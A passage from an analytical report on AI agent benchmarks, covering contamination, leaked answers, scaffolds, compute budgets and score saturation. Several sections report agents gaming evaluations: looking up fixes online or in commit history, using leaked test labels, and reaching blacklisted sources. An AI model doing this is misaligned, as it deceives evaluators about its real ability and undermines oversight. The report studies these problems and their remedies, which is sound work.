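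MLE-bench also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions by hand to hide their origin, for example by removing the contest's name and all references to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of its attempts with the new descriptions (standard error 1.0 points) and 8.5% with the originals (0.6 points). The true difference could therefore be about two points, almost a quarter of the medal rate. An agent might still recognise a contest from its data.

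Chan and colleagues checked for direct copying by comparing the agents' code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each contest. A similarity above 60% would have disqualified the attempt, but they found no plagiarism in any medal-winning submission. This check can't detect an agent that remembers the winners' strategy and writes its own code for it.

These findings are reassuring about GPT-4o, which won few medals. Chan and colleagues don't claim the same for later models, and they had already seen signs of memorised data. Given a few rows of data from Kaggle's contest on predicting who survived the Titanic, GPT-4's base model could produce several of the rows that followed. Memorised test answers would be harder to use in MLE-bench, because its rules require the agent to make its predictions with a model.

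### Answers in the files of MLE-bench

In at least four of the 75 contests, the files that MLE-bench gives the agent reveal the test answers. In Random Acts of Pizza, the agent has to predict whether strangers on the internet granted a request for a free pizza. One column of the data contains the giver's username, if known, which makes perfect predictions trivial. Extra files reveal the answers in contests on recognising gestures, locating smartphones and outlining structures in images of kidneys.

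An agent that wins medals in these four contests by reading the answers gains up to 5.3 points on the full benchmark. Only the pizza contest is in MLE-bench Lite, where it is worth 4.5 points. An agent can benefit without intending to cheat, because a program that looks for useful columns would find the one with the giver's name by itself.

The maintainers have postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark so that existing results remain comparable. Until then, the public leaderboard has a column called "Known Leakage", which marks agents that, according to their developers, use leaked test labels. Two of the marked agents held the top scores in early 2026. The column covers only submissions after 24 April 2025 and depends on developers noticing and admitting the leak, so an empty entry doesn't show that an agent worked without the leaked answers.

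### Fixes in the commit history

A project's repository stores every saved change, or *commit*, in a hidden folder called `.git`. SWE-bench set each project's files back to their state before the fix, but for many tasks the folder still contained later commits, including the fix. An agent could find the fix with a single search command.

At first, agents seldom gained much from access to later versions of the code. In a study published in late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search the records of five models that had each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits in some runs but never at the fix itself. OpenAI's o3 had solved two tasks after finding a newer version of the code online. CAISI confirmed these cases by hand but warns that the search may have missed others.

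Newer agents look up answers much more often. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes tests by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Cursor used a language model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. This review indicated that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the commit history in 9%. Cursor then deleted the commit history, blocked the web except for sites that supply software packages, and ran the benchmark again.

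| Agent's model | Pro score with open access | Pro score with access sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 |

Cursor's audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when the environment was sealed. If sealing the environment did no other harm, Claude could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the answer. As with memorised patches, the number of copied answers greatly overstates the inflation in the score. Even the 14-point drop may overstate it, because blocking the web also stops an agent from reading documentation. Jain adds that the rate of copying depends on the prompt, and that agents copied more when Cursor told them to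 keep working without stopping.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits from their task environments, but evaluators may still have old copies, as Cursor did. Removing the commits is also not enough if the agent can reach the internet. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a run in which the agent tried to download Django's more recent history from GitHub and search it for the class it had to fix.

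The Center for AI Safety therefore hides the original history on SWE-bench Pro, gives the agent a new one with a single commit, and blocks GitHub's addresses. It warns that these measures may be incomplete and that the official environments may still be open to leakage. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced Pro in its coding index with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the commit history. An agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook one with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole change. Version 2.1 of the index no longer includes DeepSWE either, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

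### Forbidden sources in PaperBench

PaperBench's agents can browse the web, but each paper has a blacklist covering the authors' code and any other replications that Starace and colleagues knew of. A program searched the agents' logs for the blacklisted addresses, and people reviewed the hits. Starace and colleagues found that agents had used blacklisted sources in 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) and gave those runs a score of 0.

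The program would miss a copy of the code at an address that isn't on the blacklist. The blacklist also doesn't prevent contamination, because the papers date from 2024 and models trained since then may have learned from the authors' code.

### What the remedies secure and give up

The simplest protection against contamination is a *canary string*, a unique, meaningless sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in their files. AI developers can then exclude every document containing it from their training data. OpenAI recommends strict use of these strings, along with password protection for published tasks. The method depends on the developers' cooperation and misses copies that lack the string. It is also of little use for SWE-bench, because Django's source code and release notes are on the web independently of the benchmark and contain no canary string.

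SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep adding tasks from recent issues, so evaluators can test a model on issues that are newer than its training data. This protection is stronger but temporary, since issues from March 2026 may be in the training data of models released later that year. When the tasks change every month, a higher score may also just mean that the new tasks are easier, so a fair comparison requires rerunning older models on them. Chen, Yang and colleagues object that these benchmarks are too small and cover too few types of issue. Rapid replacement also leaves little time for the kind of expert review that produced Verified. The fixes are usually online by the time an issue becomes a task, so evaluators still have to seal the environment.

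Private splits stay useful longer, but outsiders can't check them for faulty tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, covered only the public tasks. Pro keeps its choice of held-out tasks secret, but they come from open-source projects, so the fixes are public. Only its commercial tasks come from private code, and testing a model over the internet sends even those to the company that runs it. The evaluator has to trust that company not to train on them.

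Tasks that experts write in private, as for OpenAI's GDPval, have no earlier solution to memorise or look up. The same was true of RE-Bench's seven environments when METR built them by hand, but such work is laborious, and seven is a typical number for it. Taking tasks from a company's own code, as Cursor does for CursorBench, takes less work. Jain prefers this because agents can then use the web as they would in real work without finding the answers there. But Cursor also sells one of the models it tests, and nobody outside the company can check whether the tasks suit that model better than its competitors.

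## How scaffolds, computing resources and repeated attempts change the score

Even when the tests are fair and the answers are out of reach, a score belongs to a model, a scaffold and a budget together:

score = f(model, scaffold, budget)

An agent's score can depend on its budget, which includes the time limit, hardware, spending limit and number of attempts. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Pro, for example, was more than a third lower under a limit of $2 per task.

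A single score therefore shows only roughly how well a model does with the scaffold and budget used in the test. A better scaffold might raise the score, and a different one might change which of two models scores higher.

### A loop, a loop without an exit, and a tree

The simplest scaffold is a loop of tool calls, like the BasicAgent that Starace and colleagues used for PaperBench's main experiment. Researchers often call this design ReAct, because the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model decides what to try, when to check its work and when to stop, and if it stops early, the rest of its 12 hours goes unused.

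IterativeAgent, also from PaperBench, is the same loop with two changes. The model can't end the run before the time is up, and it is prompted to work in small steps.

AIDE, the scaffold behind the best results in the MLE-bench paper, takes more decisions away from the model. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe it as a search through a tree of programs:

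1. *Draft.* The model writes a short plan and a complete program that trains a model and saves its predictions. AIDE asks for several such drafts.
2. *Score.* Each program estimates its own accuracy by cross-validation. It divides the training data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. The average is the program's validation score.
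3. *Debug.* If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and writes a repaired version.
4. *Improve.* AIDE picks the program with the highest validation score and asks the model for exactly one change, such as a new training schedule.
5. *Submit.* AIDE repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, then submits the program with the highest validation score.

The search is *greedy* because it always builds on the current best program. It can get stuck on a mediocre approach, since a different approach may need several improvements before it scores higher.

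AIRA, which Toledo and colleagues built on AIDE, can use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead. Starting from the root of the tree, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

Q(v) + c √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

Here Q(v) is the average score of the programs in branch v, N(v) is the number of visits to that branch, and N(u) is the number of visits to the point where v splits off. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. If branch A averages 0.80 after eight visits and branch B averages 0.70 after one, then with c = 0.25 the formula gives 0.93 for A and 1.07 for B. The search therefore tries B next, whereas a greedy search would stay with A.

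According to *FML-bench* (2026), the first version of The AI Scientist produced a batch of ideas and carried out each one without learning from the others. Version 2 instead uses a tree search and a journal that carries lessons from one branch to another.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench with AIDE and two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB.

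| Scaffold | Valid submission | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The medal rate varied by a factor of ten across scaffolds, but by less than a factor of six across the four models Chan and colleagues tested with AIDE. OpenHands produced almost as many valid files as AIDE, so AIDE's lead did not come mainly from submitting more of them. OpenHands and MLAB often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although the instructions told them to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the time was up or it had produced 500 programs. MLAB also tended to open files with thousands of lines, which filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The comparison doesn't show how much of AIDE's advantage came from its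 tree search and how much from continuing to run.

PaperBench's two scaffolds offer a closer look at stopping, because both are loops with similar tools.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Claude scores almost eight points higher than o1 in one column and more than eight points lower in the other, and both gaps are many times the standard errors. A reader who saw only one column would confidently pick the wrong model as the higher scorer in the other.

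Claude seldom stopped early under BasicAgent, so it had little to gain from a scaffold that prevents it from doing so. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They think Claude might beat o1 again if the only change to BasicAgent were removing the option to stop, but they did not test this.

The scaffold can also change which of two models scores higher when both come from the same developer. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 other Kaggle tasks. The score reflects how the agent would have ranked against human contestants.

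| Model | With AIDE | With MLE-Dojo's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.0 | 29.1 |

The smaller model did better with AIDE and far worse with the other scaffold, where it made a valid submission on only 27.4% of the tasks. On MLE-bench Lite, it won six medals with AIDE, four with a ReAct loop and two with AIRA. The larger model won three with AIDE, three with ReAct and four with AIRA. MLE-bench Lite has only 22 contests, so differences of one or two medals could be chance.

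Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving similar tasks. This raised the model's rate of valid submissions on MLE-Dojo from 59.7% to 66.1% with AIDE, but lowered it from 71.0% to 17.7% with MLE-Dojo's own scaffold. A scaffold that favours no company may therefore still disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to work in another.

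### Which part of a scaffold does the work

Toledo and colleagues separated two parts of AIDE that earlier comparisons had changed together: the *search policy*, which decides which program to work on next, and the *operators*, which are the instructions for drafting, debugging and improving a program. They ran their experiments on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, mostly with DeepSeek-R1.

Replacing AIDE's greedy policy with a more sophisticated search made almost no difference with the same operators. Removing the running summary of earlier attempts that AIDE shows to the model also made little difference. New operators, with the greedy policy unchanged, raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. They prompt the model for simple solutions first and more complex ones later, and show it only earlier attempts relevant to its current step. Adding Monte Carlo tree search to these operators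 raised the rate to about 47%. Overall, Toledo and colleagues report an improvement from 39.6% to 47.7%, mostly from the new operators.

The new operators also prompt the model to reason at greater length, and it wrote about twice as many tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from better instructions.

### Choosing the final answer

A search produces many programs, but the agent can submit only one. AIDE and AIRA choose the program with the highest validation score. If they had chosen the one with the best hidden test score from the same search, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher, a larger gain than Toledo and colleagues got from all their changes to the scaffold.

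The highest validation score can mislead because it partly reflects chance. Suppose all the programs in a search are equally good and their validation scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 will then look about 0.9 points better than it is, and the best of 500 about 1.5 points better. A longer search finds better programs, but it also increases this overestimate. In AIDE's runs, the validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the real medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

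Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, meaning that the agents had gradually adapted their programs to the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much the same team at Meta, argues that most of the effect was measurement noise. In the older scaffolds, each program split the data in its own way and reported its own score, so a program could dominate the search because of a favourable split or a bug. AIRA2 sets aside 10% of the training data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final program. It hides the answers in both sets from the agent and scores every program itself.

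Hambardzumyan and colleagues found hardly any difference between choosing solutions by the data that guided the search and choosing them by untouched data. If the agents had been overfitting, the first method should have given much worse results. With the fixed sets, results also kept improving for 72 hours. The researchers caution that true overfitting may still appear in longer searches.

### More time and more hardware

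Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one component of AIRA2 at a time and measured the result after 3, 24 and 72 hours. They used 30 MLE-bench contests, most of medium complexity. The table gives the average leaderboard percentile, with standard errors of roughly three to four points.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2, 8 GPUs, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
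| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Programs report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| 8 GPUs, but attempts share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One-shot operators in place of ReAct agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Full AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Reliable scoring added 15 points at 24 hours, about as much as seven extra GPUs did and more than a newer model did. Going from four GPUs to eight made no clear difference.

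Extra hardware helps only if the agent uses it. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, all within the margin of error. In the records they read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second GPU. The AIRA2 scaffold assigns a GPU to each of its parallel workers, so the model doesn't have to choose to use the extra ones.

On MLE-bench, GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues extended the time limit from 24 to 100 hours and allowed ten times as many programs. On PaperBench, o1 with IterativeAgent rose from 24.4% to 26.0% when it had 36 hours instead of 12. Newer agents seem to benefit more from extra time. On the MLE-bench leaderboard, PiEvolve, an agent that runs mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, has a medal rate of 52.0% with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24.

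More time can also change which scaffold is best. When Toledo and colleagues let their agents run for 90 hours, AIDE levelled off, while AIRA continued to improve with either search policy. After about 50 hours, the version with Monte Carlo tree search began to get worse, while the greedy version kept improving to about 53% before it declined too. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed in a ReAct loop, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model did best with 30. Beyond that, its context window overflowed, and it often repeated itself after losing track of earlier work.

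Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarise the effects of time and parallel workers in a formula fitted to the results with Gemini 3.0 Pro:

percentile = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here t is the time in hours and N is the number of workers, each with its own GPU. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives a percentile of 57 for one worker and 74 for eight after 24 hours, close to the measured 56.8 and 71.8. Once the percentile is high, each doubling of the time or the number of workers adds less than the previous doubling.

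They assumed that the constant 4.854 reflects the scaffold and that the other two constants partly reflect the model. To test this, they kept 4.854 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and estimated the other two from runs with one and two workers. The formula then predicted the eight-worker results to within about 3.6 points. This is a rare attempt to separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's, although it covers only two closely related models and one scaffold.

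### Starting again or continuing

Extra computing time can go into one long run or several separate ones. With six attempts per contest, taking up to 144 hours in total, GPT-4o won at least one medal in 17.0% of contests, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with a single attempt. A single 100-hour run by GPT-4o reached only 11.8%, so using extra time for separate attempts looks more productive than extending one run.

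Much of that advantage may come from pass@6's assumption that an oracle picks the best attempt. The version of AIRA2 that made independent attempts had to choose its final program without seeing the test scores. It led the single-GPU version at first, but after 72 hours it had reached only the 65th percentile, slightly above the single GPU's 63.5. When the eight workers could build on one another's programs, they reached 76.0. Separate attempts help an agent escape a bad start, but they can't use what earlier attempts discovered.

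With Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight GPUs, AIRA2 reached a percentile of 81.5 in 24 hours. CobraAgent, the best of the other agents that Hambardzumyan and colleagues list, reached 72.7 with one GPU. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 GPU-hours as CobraAgent, it was at 71.7. CobraAgent also won medals in 78.9% of its attempts, compared with 72.2% for AIRA2 after the full 24 hours. AIRA2's lead therefore depends on both its larger computing budget and the choice of metric.

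### Differences between machines

Toledo and colleagues also ran AIDE with o1-preview, the combination that had led the first MLE-bench results, in their own software environment. Its medal rate on the Lite contests was 45.9%, compared with 35.2% in the original runs. Although the model and search method were the same, this increase was larger than the one from all the improvements to the operators and search policy combined.

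They credit their environment, which they designed to be reliable in long runs. This is plausible, because some of the original runs had ended early when a command overloaded the machine. But they also replaced the original A10 GPU with a much more powerful Nvidia H200, and cut the time limit for each program from nine hours to four. GPT-4o had gained nothing from a second GPU, but that doesn't show whether o1-preview could benefit from a faster one with more memory. The ten points are best read as the combined effect of hardware and software.

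An evaluator who compares a new agent with a published score may therefore be measuring the difference between two computer systems. The effect is probably smaller on SWE-bench, where most tasks need little computing power. An evaluator can avoid the problem by rerunning the older agent on the new system. Toledo and colleagues did this, but with o1-preview they could rerun only one agent before OpenAI withdrew the model.

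### Whether stronger models need less help

If better models could plan, debug and manage their time without help, the choice of scaffold would gradually stop mattering. MLE-bench's public leaderboard seems at first to support this. These are its entries for agents with Gemini 2.5 Pro or mainly Gemini 3 Pro:

| Model | Agent | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | 12 hours | 38.7% |
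| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent | 24 hours | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | 24 hours | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent 2.0 | 24 hours | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Leeroo | 24 hours | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PiEvolve | 12 hours | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PiEvolve | 24 hours | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MLEvolve | 12 hours | 61.3% |

The results span 21 points with the older model and 11 with the newer one. However, the agents' developers chose their own hardware and time limits, and those with poor results may not have submitted them. The agent that scored 59.6% may also not have run on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list what appears to be the same agent, under the name FM-Agent 2.0, as running on Gemini 3.0 Pro.

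Their own comparison on 30 contests, however, suggests that scaffolds still matter for strong models. With Gemini 3.0 Pro and one GPU, the original AIRA won medals in 25.8% of attempts and MLEvolve in 57.8%.

*MARS* reports that AIRA's medal rate on the 15 high-complexity contests rose from 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, with the scaffold unchanged. According to the leaderboard, Famou-Agent had already scored 33.3% on those contests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each agent made three attempts per contest, Famou-Agent won only one more medal in 45 attempts than AIRA did with Gemini 3 Pro, so the better scaffold raised the medal rate about as much as the better model did.

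Some parts of a scaffold matter less when the agent has more resources. In AIRA2, replacing one-shot operators with ReAct agents, which can run code and correct their mistakes before returning a program, raised the score by 5.5 percentile points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72. With more time, the one-shot version could make up for its weaker operators by trying again. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three copies of a strong agent in parallel and found no clear improvement.

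The parts of a scaffold that still help seem to be those that provide something the model can't easily produce through more reasoning, such as a reliable estimate of its score or the coordination of several GPUs. Scaffolds that mainly keep a model from stopping early are more likely to become unnecessary, and Claude's results on PaperBench show that they can lower the score of a model that doesn't need them. Most of this evidence comes from Kaggle contests, where trying many solutions helps. DeepSWE-preview's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by only about three points between Bjarnason and colleagues' two scaffolds, but two scaffolds and one fairly weak model are too little evidence to conclude that scaffolds matter less for software repair.

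### One standard scaffold, or the best for each model

An evaluator can run all the models in the same scaffold to compare them under the same setup, or look for the best scaffold for each model to compare how well each can perform.

A standard scaffold shows how much the result changes when only the model is replaced. This helps a company that has already built its tools decide whether to upgrade the model, and it helps researchers track progress over several years. But the results are specific to that scaffold. PaperBench would have favoured Claude or o1 depending on which scaffold it adopted as its standard, and even a simple loop can favour one model over another.

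Testing each model with its best scaffold shows what people could get it to do with current methods. Safety teams need this figure because people who want to misuse a model, and laboratories that want to automate research, won't limit themselves to a standard scaffold. The best result so far is not an upper limit, since a better scaffold can raise it. With the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, the original AIRA won medals in 25.8% of attempts on the 30 contests, and AIRA2 on a single GPU won them in 41.1%.

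Reporting each model's score with its best scaffold introduces an upward bias, because the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high. If an evaluator tries five equally good scaffolds and each score has a standard error of two points, the best of the five will overstate the true score by about 2.3 points on average. The overstatement is greater for a model whose developer tried 20 scaffolds than for one tested with only one. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing a scaffold on MLE-bench's seven development contests or PaperBench's two development papers, then running only that scaffold on the real benchmark. With so few development tasks, however, the chosen scaffold may not be the best one.

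Evaluators could avoid choosing between the policies by running every model in several scaffolds and publishing all the scores. A lead in every scaffold would be much stronger evidence about the models than a lead in one. But at Starace and colleagues' prices for o1, running three models once in each of two scaffolds on all of PaperBench would cost about $56,000, including grading.

An easier improvement is to report the test conditions in full. Chan and colleagues ask developers to state the model, the scaffold, the hardware, the running time, whether the agent had internet access and whether its prompts contained any solutions to Kaggle contests. MLE-bench's leaderboard has columns for the model and the running time but none for hardware, so an agent with eight GPUs and an agent with one can both be listed as 24-hour results.

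## Saturation: when the scores stop telling systems apart

A benchmark is saturated when its scores can no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones. A better scaffold or a faster machine may add a few points to a score, which hardly matters when two models are 30 points apart but can change which one ranks first when they are two points apart.

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends partly on which systems are being compared. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, ran 88 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and got scores from 7.8% to 97.0%. The benchmark easily separates the strongest combinations from the weakest, but the top seven are within two percentage points of each other.

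### Why scores bunch together

Scores can bunch together for three reasons, each with its own remedy:

- Systems solve every sound task. The benchmark has become too easy, and researchers need harder tasks.
- The remaining tasks are broken. Good systems all stop at about the same score until someone repairs or removes the faulty tasks.
- The differences are smaller than the noise. One system may still be better, but researchers need more tasks or more runs to show it.

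Noise becomes a problem near the top even when every task is sound. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores, p₁ and p₂, on n tasks is roughly

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Suppose a new model halves the failures of an older one on 500 tasks. If the score rises from 50% to 75%, the 25-point gain is more than eight times its standard error of 3.0 points. If the score rises from 96% to 98%, the two-point gain is less than twice its standard error of 1.1 points. These standard errors treat the two sets of results as independent. A task-by-task comparison can be more precise, because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

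On Vals AI's list, Claude Opus 5 is first with 97.0% and Claude Fable 5 is seventh with 95.0%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so even this gap could be due to chance.

Results for individual tasks help distinguish the causes. If every strong system fails the same few tasks, those tasks may be broken and should be checked. If the failures change from run to run, the cause is probably noise. Princeton HAL's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a small subset of Verified, shows how often each agent solved each task. It also gives the share of tasks solved by at least one agent as a sign of saturation. That share is like pass@k computed across all the agents. It cannot fall as more agents are added, so it may reach 100% long before any single agent does.

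### The 84% ceiling on Verified

OpenAI's audit found 82 seriously flawed tasks among the 500 in Verified. If nobody could pass those tasks without already knowing the answers, the highest honest score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best score when OpenAI published the audit in February 2026 was 80.9%, about 14 tasks below that ceiling. OpenAI had noticed that progress was slowing, with a gain of only six points in six months. There's An AI For That, a website that collects developers' scores, lists three leading models from that winter less than two tasks apart: Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%.

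The tasks that remained unsolved may not all have been broken. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a model's score of 80.9% included 31 such passes, the model would have solved only about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%, leaving about 45 unsolved.

Later models scored above the ceiling. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and by September Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. That score means Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

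OpenAI had said the flaws made tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Either many of the flaws were less serious than that, or the models were helped by memorized solutions, lucky guesses or answers they could find while working. Probably both are true, but the scores can't be used to separate the two effects. Vals AI ran its agents in isolated containers but doesn't say whether they could reach the internet or find later commits in the project's history.

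The few remaining failures are probably caused more by unfair tests, vague instructions or chance than by difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, second on the list with 96.4%, solved all 45 tasks that reviewers had expected to take more than an hour. All 18 of its failures were on shorter tasks.

A saturated benchmark can still be useful for comparing costs. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10, and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.04 while scoring 93.0%. For a company with simple repairs to make, the difference in cost may matter much more than the last four percentage points.

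### Passing broken tasks on Pro

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set are broken, so the best score of 80.3% must include some of them. Each of the two reviews in OpenAI's audit gives a minimum number of broken tasks solved, assuming that the model solved every sound task.

| | AI-assisted review | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks, out of 731 | 200 | 249 |
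| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks broken mainly by lenient tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passed despite some other fault, at least | 26 | 36 |

Lenient tests can explain only part of the excess. Even if the model passed every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading.

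An agent can pass such a task if it has memorized the fix, looks it up, or guesses the missing detail from how the project handles similar cases. The model almost certainly passed more broken tasks than the minimum. If it solved 90% of the tasks that the engineers considered sound, it must have passed 153 of the 249 broken ones.

So 70% on Pro and 84% on Verified were never real limits. The calculation is still useful as a warning, because a score above those levels must include successes that don't reflect the skill the benchmark was built to measure.

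### From 2% to 97% on SWE-bench

The table shows how the scores rose. R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, compiled the figures for Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's system card.

| Date | Test | Score | Model and scaffold | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Claude 2 with a search program | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | 16% | GPT-4o, best open scaffold | OpenAI |
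| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% | GPT-4o, best open scaffold | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, developer's set-up | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Verified | 87.6% | Claude Opus 4.7, developer's set-up | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5, developer's set-up | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Verified | 97.0% | Claude Opus 5, mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI |
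| September 2025 | Pro | 23.3% | GPT-5, SWE-Agent | Deng and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Pro | 64.3% | Claude Opus 4.7, developer's set-up | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5, developer's set-up | Anthropic |

A chart of SWE-bench scores that runs from 2% to 97% combines results from two different tests, the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score doubled in August 2024 when OpenAI replaced the original tasks with the Verified ones, although the model had not changed.

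Different scaffolds explain many of the conflicting scores on Verified. For example, three different scores for Claude Opus 4.5 can all be correct. Anthropic reports 80.9%. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the model at 76.8% on a leaderboard that gives every model the same command-line scaffold. Vals AI, which also lets models use only a command line, measured 76.4%.

A model does not always score higher with its developer's own scaffold. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the plain mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI changed its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved so much that it now leaves the older results out of its main chart.

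Vals AI used the same scaffold throughout, so its figures are better suited to comparing successive Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored 76.4%, 78.2%, 82.0%, 88.6% and 97.0%. The gains grew with each release, even though the test should have had little room left for improvement. Better models and greater exposure to the answers are both possible explanations, and these scores alone are not enough to separate them.

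Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, but the test conditions also changed. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch and 41.8% in a less restrictive set-up, so about 18 of the 57 points could come from the set-up rather than from newer models.

As on PaperBench, the set-up can reverse the order of two models. CAIS ran several on Pro with a single command-line scaffold called Terminus-2.

| Model | CAIS's score | Developer's score |
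|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 4.3 points in the developers' own reported scores, but Claude leads by 6.2 points when CAIS tests both. When CAIS switched GPT-5.4 to the Codex scaffold, its score rose to 54.7%, so the scaffold accounted for more than half of the gap between CAIS's and OpenAI's figures for that model.

In April 2026, Anthropic's SWE-bench Pro score for Claude Opus 4.7 was 64.3%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The blogger ddxgz argued in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic had found signs of memorisation in some of the tasks. It said that Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 by a similar margin when those tasks were excluded. That is reassuring about progress between the two Claude models, but a comparison with GPT-5.5 would require running both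 models on the same tasks under the same conditions.

### MLE-bench is saturated only in part

The best medal rate on MLE-bench has more than quadrupled since 2024. The scores in the table come from the public leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain. Developers run their own agents and submit the grading reports.

| Date | Agent and model | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 24 hours | 17.1% (16.9% in the paper) |
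| May 2025 | AIRA, o3 | 24 hours | 31.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis, GPT-5-Codex | 24 hours | 48.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray, four models together | 24 hours | 77.8%, with declared leakage |

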